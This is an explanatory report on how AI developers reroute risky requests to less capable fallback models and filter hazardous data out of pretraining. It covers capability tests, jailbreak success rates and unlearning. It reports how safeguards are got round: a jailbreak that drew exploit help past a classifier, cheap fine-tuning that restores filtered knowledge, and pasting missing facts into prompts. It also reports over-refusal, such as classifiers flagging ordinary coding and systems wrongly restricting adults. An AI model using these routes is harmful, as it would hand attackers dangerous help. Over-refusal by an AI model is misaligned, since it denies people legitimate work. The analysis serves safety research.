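In summer 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Fable 5 now falls back much less often when asked to explain a patient's blood test results, but Anthropic still doesn't recommend it for professional biology research.

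For cybersecurity, Anthropic published its intended treatment of four groups of activity on Fable 5.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
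| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware to see how it works | Allow, apart from false positives |

Defenders sometimes need the prohibited techniques too. For example, they may try to hide from their own security software, as an attacker would, to test whether it notices. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with these techniques because it thinks they help attackers much more than defenders. High-risk dual-use work helps the two more equally. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company pays to try to break into its systems, does much the same things as a criminal but has permission.

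The rule about finding flaws depends on what other models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block the search. Once many widely available models can find it, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. This is a sensible way to measure the extra danger a model creates, but it must be difficult to apply. The classifier has to judge how hard a flaw is to find, possibly before anyone has found it, and the correct answer can change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

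OpenAI's categories look similar to Anthropic's, but the companies treat some activities differently. Anthropic considers analysing malware benign, whereas OpenAI listed it among the uses that its trusted access programme supports. A malware analyst might therefore need to verify their identity with OpenAI but not with Anthropic.

### What the safety margin is for

The low-risk group overlaps heavily with Anthropic's safety margin. The margin catches dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are, and it gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a request past the classifier only if the request was already close to the boundary. If the margin is wide, the attacker probably gets something harmless.

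Anthropic used this argument to explain the incident behind the US export order of June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin.

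Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, since the order had forced it to withdraw its best models. But its comparison with other models is still relevant, because the jailbreak added little danger if an attacker could have got the same help from Opus 4.8. The comparison covers only the flaws described in Amazon's report, so it can't show what else an attacker might have found with the technique.

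Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, and reported that the classifier did so in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A developer can always catch more dangerous requests by widening the margin, but the classifier will then flag more legitimate ones too. To flag fewer legitimate requests without letting more attacks through, the developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes between them, which Anthropic said it had developed for biology in August.

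### Stricter mode on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, a level above High. OpenAI restricts some dual-use help for all ordinary Astra users. For example, its monitor blocks large-scale searches for software flaws and help with fixing a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. Verified users can get some of this help through trusted access.

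Stricter mode adds restrictions for accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. OpenAI says it rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that Astra would normally give. In biology, its restrictions cover a wider range of dual-use questions. OpenAI's monitors also consider more context for these accounts, which should make it easier to spot an attack spread over several conversations.

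A user can draw this scrutiny to their account by repeatedly trying to combine exploits into a larger attack or to get practical biological instructions that OpenAI's rules forbid. The thresholds vary by product, and possible responses include a stricter mode and, at the most severe, suspension.

Stricter mode is much better than the original Codex design for legitimate users flagged by mistake, because they keep OpenAI's most capable model for everything outside the restricted areas. A flagged security professional could still use Astra to write a report or build a website, whereas a flagged Codex account apparently lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex for all its work.

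The disadvantage of stricter mode is that Astra keeps its dangerous capabilities. Someone who jailbreaks it may reach the abilities that made OpenAI classify it as Critical, whereas a jailbroken fallback model can give only as much help as its weaker abilities allow. Stricter mode therefore depends more on Astra's resistance to jailbreaks and on the monitors that check its answers.

OpenAI has published little evidence on how well the stricter mode works. With the mode on, Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for responding safely in biology. That score doesn't measure how often Astra refused harmless questions, which would matter to a wrongly flagged scientist.

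There is better evidence that access settings can greatly change what one model will do. OpenAI offers verified defenders a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a small exploit to prove a flaw was real, compared with 92% when it used Daybreak Blue. These tests show how far OpenAI can loosen restrictions for trusted users, but not how accurately it chooses which users to restrict more tightly.

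OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later in September 2026. They use the safeguards from GPT-5.6, so a user may face different rules depending on which GPT-6 model they select.

### Rerouting to protect the user

ChatGPT also reroutes conversations for the user's own protection, and in these cases the safer model may be the more capable one. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, because these models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that the system chose a model for each message and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. The Decoder reported that users had also identified a special version called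 "gpt-5-chat-safety". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and said that the company had to tolerate false positives to detect such rare cases. It also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That figure measures the quality of the answers and doesn't show how often the system reroutes the wrong conversations.

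Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed people in ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version of ChatGPT, if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The estimate draws on signals such as the topics a person discusses and the times of day they use ChatGPT, and it can override the date of birth they gave. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply tighter limits for these users on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content. When the company is unsure of someone's age, it treats them as a minor, as described in OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*. Adults can remove the restrictions by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had wrongly restricted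 some adults. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the predictions are "not perfect" but gives no error rate.

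## Less capable models as the safer choice: evidence from capability tests

Rerouting a dangerous request can prevent harm only to the extent that the fallback model is worse at the dangerous task than the model the user chose. The remaining risk depends on how capable the fallback model is at that task.

Developers estimate both with capability tests, such as breaking into software or working out why a virology experiment failed. They often switch off safeguards during these tests so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The tests allow fairly direct comparisons between models, but a high score doesn't show that an attacker would succeed in the real world. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompts or software tools might get more out of the same model, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

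### GPT-5.3-Codex: a clear gap on one test out of three

OpenAI ran three cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rerouted users away from. The model did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. On CVE-Bench, which involves finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

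The gap was clearer in the third test, Cyber Range, in which models try to carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight (53%). The newer model was better at long operations with unreliable connections or missing information.

However, OpenAI sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, not to GPT-5.2-Codex. The closest model in the tests is GPT-5.2-thinking, which scored 47% on Cyber Range. OpenAI apparently counted four new scenarios as failures in that score, although it lists no result for them. On the other 11 scenarios, GPT-5.2-thinking passed seven and GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten, a smaller gap than in the headline figures.

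The security company Irregular found no clear gap between GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2-thinking succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also did better at finding and exploiting flaws (80% against 72%), and the two models tied at 53% on evading detection. Irregular seems to have run the models with different supporting software, so these results don't prove that the older model was the better attacker, but they give little reason to think it was much worse.

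OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability because it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's own tests. A small improvement can move a model into a new category, even if its predecessor is nearly as useful to an attacker. Rerouting may still have helped because GPT-5.2-thinking followed OpenAI's cybersecurity rules slightly more often than GPT-5.3-Codex did.

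None of the three tests closely resembles an attack on a well-defended company. Capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and Cyber Range has no defenders to notice and stop the attack. The gap between the models could be larger or smaller on real targets.

### Claude: a large gap in cybersecurity

The best published comparison of Claude models comes from ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model is given the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to write an exploit. The test awards credit for 16 steps, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The table also shows their scores on a set of virology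 questions.

| Model | Share of exploit steps completed | Complete exploits | Virology score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 2 | 0.47 |
| Opus 5 | 70% | 99 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5 | 78% | 132 | 0.56 |

These results support Anthropic's decision to send offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If harm were proportional to the number of complete exploits, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 would prevent about 98% of the harm, while replacing it with Opus 5 would prevent only 25%.

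But the estimate depends heavily on how much help an attacker needs. Opus 4.8 completed about half as many steps as Mythos 5, and a skilled hacker might be able to complete the rest, while a beginner probably couldn't. Rerouting to Opus 4.8 should therefore protect more against beginners than against experts.

The gap has probably not shrunk since then. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 in cybersecurity and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its tests.

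### Claude: a much less certain gap in biology

When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 was also its fallback model for biology. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos 5 on the virology questions, but more than twice the human experts' average of 0.22. The difference was clearer in tasks that required judgment. In a blind comparison, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time.

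Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes another such task, in which models predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Opus 4.8 did worse when given training data that could mislead it, but Mythos 5 did about as well as before.

Opus 5, which later replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, is much closer to Mythos 5 in capability. It scored higher than Mythos 5 on the virology questions and matched or beat it at predicting viral shells. Each model did better on one of two longer virology tasks. Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 more dangerous because Opus 5 is weak at long, open-ended research.

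The main example is a protein-design project with a 24-hour limit and a $10,000 budget. The model had to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in both of its attempts. In one, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 designs. In the other, it delivered none.

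This is relevant evidence, because developing a new biological weapon would also be a long project with many chances to go wrong. But it comes from three runs, only one of them by Mythos 5. The weakness may also be easier to overcome than a lack of knowledge, because a scientist supervising Opus 5 could tell it to stop checking and move on. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 excels at well-defined tasks with verifiable results.

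Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 more thoroughly than Opus 5. In the exercise that gave the strongest sign of danger, six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for Opus 5, reasoning that it was no more capable overall than Mythos 5. The tests therefore don't show how much the same biologists could have done with Opus 5, the fallback model.

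### What an attacker gets from both models together

Anthropic published a graph at Fable 5's launch showing that its classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. In this test, Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of sending them to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to get around the safeguards. The graph shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised attacks, but not how much help an attacker would get from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together.

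The system card partly fills this gap. In it, Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity because the classifiers catch cybersecurity requests and Opus 4.8 answers them. This is to be expected in a test that consists almost entirely of requests the classifiers flag.

A real attack also involves ordinary work, such as planning and general programming, which Fable 5 might do without triggering a classifier. The two models together could then be more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8 alone. Anthropic could measure this by giving testers a long project with rerouting switched on, then comparing their results with those of testers using only Opus 4.8 or only Mythos 5.

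### How fallback models age

As its main models improve, a developer can keep an old fallback model or replace it with a newer one. Anthropic has done both. Opus 4.8 still handles offensive cybersecurity requests rerouted from Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Keeping the older model limits the danger, but legitimate users who trigger the classifier by mistake lose more with each new release, because the gap between the fallback and the model they wanted grows.

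In biology, the switch to Opus 5 gave these users better answers but narrowed the safety gap. The fallback model's virology score rose from 0.47 to 0.59, higher than Mythos 5's score when Anthropic decided that Fable 5 needed rerouting for biology. Opus 5.5, the next model in the line, was capable enough to need its own biology rerouting, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

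OpenAI's models have changed just as quickly. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was the only model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. By July, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). These include Luna, the smallest, which serves as the retry option for delayed requests. GPT-6 Luna is also High in both areas.

Newer models score much higher on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that replaced GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol as its "safer" model would give flagged users a model more capable of such attacks than the one that prompted the original restrictions.

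Still, the High category covers a wide range of ability. This table compares the three GPT-6 models on two cybersecurity tests and two biology tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting recently disclosed browser flaws | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Exploiting known flaws in various software (ExploitGym) | 11.6% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.1% | 50.6% | 55.8% |
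| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 38.6% | 45.3% | 48.4% |

The results suggest that rerouting users from Astra to Luna would greatly reduce the help available for cyberattacks but make much less difference in biology, though OpenAI hasn't said that it uses Luna as a fallback. Luna's virology score is well above the 31% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong human expert. But the gap between the two models in biology may be larger than it looks, because Astra refused more of the questions than earlier models did. Counting its refusals as correct answers would raise both of its biology scores to about 63%.

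The choice of test also matters in cybersecurity. On the original ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and GPT-6 Luna 43.4%, but OpenAI suspects that the models had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built the recent-flaw test in the table from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Luna exploited none of them, which suggests that tests on old flaws can make a fallback model look more dangerous than it is.

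### Whether older models are easier to jailbreak

A fallback model's lower ability is less reassuring if attackers can jailbreak it more easily. OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. This table shows how often each model refused to give harmful help.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |
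| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |

Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ greatly in biology, but other AI models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. For the test, OpenAI also switched off the classifiers that protect real users. GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to 94% of high-risk biology jailbreaks under these conditions, so that rate doesn't apply to normal use.

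Even so, Astra's improvement is probably real. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted their approach over several messages.

Comparing the GPT-6 models with one another largely avoids the problem of prompts designed to break older models. Luna resisted about 74% of high-risk biology jailbreaks and Astra 97%, so a smaller model can be easier to jailbreak even if it is just as new. Luna's scores may also overstate its resistance, because OpenAI thinks some of them reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. Newer models aren't always more resistant, since GPT-5.5 Thinking resisted more high-risk biology jailbreaks than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

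There is less evidence for Claude. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 had the most robust cybersecurity safeguards of any model it tested, including Opus 4.8. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, even when the tester used 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the tests included Fable 5's classifiers, so they can't show whether the underlying model is harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8. After a request is rerouted to Opus 4.8, safety depends on that model's own safeguards.

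To see how capability and jailbreak resistance interact, suppose OpenAI rerouted flagged cybersecurity requests from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which involves attacking real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If a model's usefulness to an attacker is proportional to the number of challenges it solves, a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 40% as useful as a jailbroken Astra.

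In the jailbreak test, 8.5% of cybersecurity attacks succeeded against Astra and 41% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If a jailbroken Astra gives one unit of help and a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 0.4, each attempt yields an average of 0.085 units from Astra and about 0.16 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Rerouting an attacker from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore nearly double the help they could expect per attempt.

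The result reverses if the attacker can keep trying. After 20 independent attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol, the fallback model, and gained 0.4 units of help. They would have an 83% chance of having jailbroken Astra, which gives an average of 0.83 units. The fallback model is safer from the sixth attempt onwards.

The real numbers would differ because the test exaggerates GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness and repeated attempts aren't independent. But jailbreak resistance should still matter most when a developer quickly bans people who try jailbreaks, and low capability when attackers can try as often as they like.

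### Why use a less capable model at all

The main practical advantage of this approach is that the fallback model already exists. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 available on the day it launched Fable 5, so it could add rerouting without a new training run. Removing hazardous material from the training data would have required training another model. The developer also knows more about an older model, having already tested it and seen how people use it.

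Legitimate users still get an answer instead of a refusal, and they may lose very little if the fallback model is good. On Anthropic's index of overall ability, which combines results from many tests, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. A student whose biology question triggers the classifier by mistake will probably get an equally good explanation from Opus 5, but a scientist running a day-long protein-design project might get nothing usable.

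## Models trained without hazardous data: evidence from training experiments

A less capable fallback model may still reproduce dangerous facts that a model trained on filtered data never learned. The evidence on data filtering comes from experiments in which researchers train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then give both the same tests. If the filtered model scores lower on virology, the filter is almost certainly the reason. The main weakness of these experiments is scale. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers use models far smaller than Claude or GPT-6, and models that small couldn't do much harm even if trained on unfiltered data.

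### How developers find hazardous text

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the developer needs an automated filter to remove the hazardous ones.

Filtering training data with a list of forbidden words takes the least compute, but it removes a lot of harmless text, because a document that mentions pathogens could be a weapons manual or advice on washing salad. A classifier that processes the whole document can distinguish the two more often, but it takes more compute to run.

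Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of artificial test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used it to check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Despite Sonnet's test results, this filter failed, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

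The smaller classifier worked better alone. Filtering the training data with it reduced a model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in ordinary science, programming or prose. This is a modest result, since guessing would score 25% and the filter removed only a third of the model's already small advantage over guessing.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens.

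The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms that an AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training a model.

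However, the classifier played only a small part in the main results. For the first 500 billion tokens, the filtered models were trained without any of the documents that the word search flagged, about 8% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, some models again used the word search alone, which removed 9.4% of documents. Others also used the classifier, which restored nearly half of the flagged documents.

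The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions too.

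Filtering had at most minor effects on general ability. The tests covered subjects from law to college biology, as well as reading comprehension and common sense about physical objects.

### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on text of their choice. This is a serious weakness of most safeguards for such models, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can usually undo refusal training and similar methods.

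O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as well as models protected by the best existing methods. The filtered models also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, but the same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a harmful subject.

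Even so, 10,000 steps of training is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 in computing, and that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding good text to be the attacker's main difficulty, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But they say nobody knows how good the text has to be.

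Fine-tuning is less of a threat to a fallback model that runs on the developer's own servers, because users can normally only send it prompts, not change its parameters. Attacks through the prompt are more relevant. The filtered models resisted computer-generated jailbreak text better than models with circuit breaking, but they did worse when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers.

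### Supplying the missing facts

A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put them to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they did well when the prompt included the abstract because they could still use the information in it.

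Models with circuit breaking struggled even when the prompt contained the answer, so circuit breaking and data filtering cover each other's weaknesses. Combining them gave the best overall protection in the tests. But an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract could defeat every defence tested, including the combination.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model gives limited extra help when its user could have found and read the same paper. The argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so if the model can explain a paper the user doesn't understand or work out why the user's attempt to repeat the experiment failed.

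The same weakness could be useful for trusted access. The developer could give everyone the same filtered model, keep the removed papers in a database, and let the model consult it only for verified users, such as vaccine researchers.

The researchers also trained models on false facts about biological weapons. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that biology-related text helped the models guess answers.

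### Removing words instead of documents

Hazardous information can appear in documents that are otherwise harmless. OpenAI's early GPT-2 model learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Similarly, a model could learn about a disease from one sentence in an article about farming.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they tried to keep the models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. Only about 23% of the documents in their collection contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents that a classifier labelled medical were not medical. Filtering whole documents would therefore leave in a lot of medical text, remove a lot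 of other text, or both.

The experiments tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. One keeps them in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did.

The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After training with the blank markers, it was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it was as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from American and Indian medical exams.

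Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. It suggests this is because small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn specialised facts, which a filtered model never sees.

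A model that knows nothing about a subject might have trouble recognising questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with blank markers refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but didn't refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

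### When the filter makes mistakes

Rathi and Radford also mislabeled some tokens on purpose. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, since a large enough model can learn the harmless material from what is left. However, removing more text makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. A developer that discovers a danger in a finished model can't fix it by filtering the last few weeks of data.

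A developer can add the missing knowledge late in training. Rathi and Radford suggest adapting Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan to biology. The developer would train a filtered model for the public, then train a copy on the missing material for trusted users. They infer from their timing results that adding the material this way would be fairly efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. Estimates by Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it may not be expensive for an attacker, at least for small models and attackers who already have the text.

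### One model with removable parts

Several research teams have tried to avoid training a separate model for each group of users. They train one model that learns the hazardous material but stores it in a part the developer can remove.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small share of a model's parameters for biology and trained the model on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. After training, they set those parameters to zero. Learning general knowledge took about 6% more computation than normal.

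This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than ordinary filtering does. In an earlier test, the team tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering quickly lost its effect when it missed a few Spanish stories. The new method was more robust because, once the reserved parameters specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters too. This tolerance could be valuable in practice, since Shilov and colleagues report that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half the documents it flagged were harmless.

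Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Training five filtered models for comparison took five times as much computation as that single run.

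Switching off a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering when the labels were accurate, and better when half the labels were missing. In that second case, the filtered models performed as well on the subjects meant to be removed as an unfiltered model does 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for the GRAM models.

This could combine the benefits of a stricter mode and a fallback model. A flagged user would keep the same model for everything except virology, and a jailbreak couldn't recover knowledge from a module that wasn't running. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

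*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many specialised sub-networks, or "experts". Only a designated set of experts trains on hazardous text. The other experts train on harmless text without the designated set, and their hazardous knowledge fades. Because this method moves knowledge that a model already has, a developer might not need to train a new model from scratch.

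### A partial replication with proteins

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on a different kind of model, the protein language model, which processes sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) much as ChatGPT processes words. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release them for anyone to download, so what the models learn in training is especially important.

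The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. As in the language experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew and did little damage to other abilities. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

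But the effect varied widely between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for influenza's family hardly changed. A developer that looked only at the average score could wrongly conclude that it had removed knowledge that was still in the model.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins also restored the largest model's performance for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. But the argument that attackers will struggle to find suitable text doesn't apply here, because most of the relevant protein data is public.

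### Why unlearning is weaker

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. It takes much less compute than training a new model, but it tends to suppress the knowledge without erasing it. Shilov and colleagues restored a model's biology knowledge with 13 million tokens of fine-tuning after unlearning, compared with 85–92 million after data filtering. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between the two methods widened as models grew.

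Newer methods are designed to make relearning harder. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) presents a method that identifies the parts a model would use to learn a forbidden subject, then alters them so that further training barely changes them.

### A weak model that knows and a strong model that can read

A model's low capability gives good protection against tasks with many difficult steps, but much less against questions with a one-line answer. Rathi and Radford's unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model would be useless for planning a research project. But when they asked it how adults usually get botulism, it correctly answered that they eat food contaminated with the bacterium that makes the toxin. That fact is on any food safety website, but if the training data had contained a hazardous fact of similar length, the model might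 have recited it just as easily.

One of the filtered models attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. A developer wants a wrong answer like this when the question is dangerous, but it would be alarming in a reply to a worried parent. A fallback model trained on filtered data therefore needs to flag questions it can't answer reliably.

A strong filtered model can still fail when the user supplies the information it lacks. Suppose a user uploads a paper about how a virus adapted to laboratory animals and asks which changes were important. The model has never read about the subject, but the answer is in the paper. The *Deep Ignorance* models could find it there with only 6.9 billion parameters. A much stronger model would also know genetics, chemistry and statistics, so it might compare the paper with a second one, explain the jargon and spot a mistake in the user's plan.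 With web search, it could find the papers itself.

The developer could use a classifier to block such papers, as Anthropic already does when its classifiers check files and search results. Filtering the training data would still help because no classifier is perfect, and an attacker using a filtered model must bring hazardous material into the conversation, where the classifier can check it. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which gives monitoring systems more to detect.

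### Comparing the two kinds of safety

| | Less capable model | Data-filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| What legitimate users lose | Some quality on any difficult task | Knowledge of the removed subject and perhaps related ones |
| Short hazardous facts | The model may know them | The model mostly doesn't, unless the filter missed them |
| Fine-tuning | Can remove refusals, but probably adds little general ability | Restored the missing knowledge for under $100 in small models |
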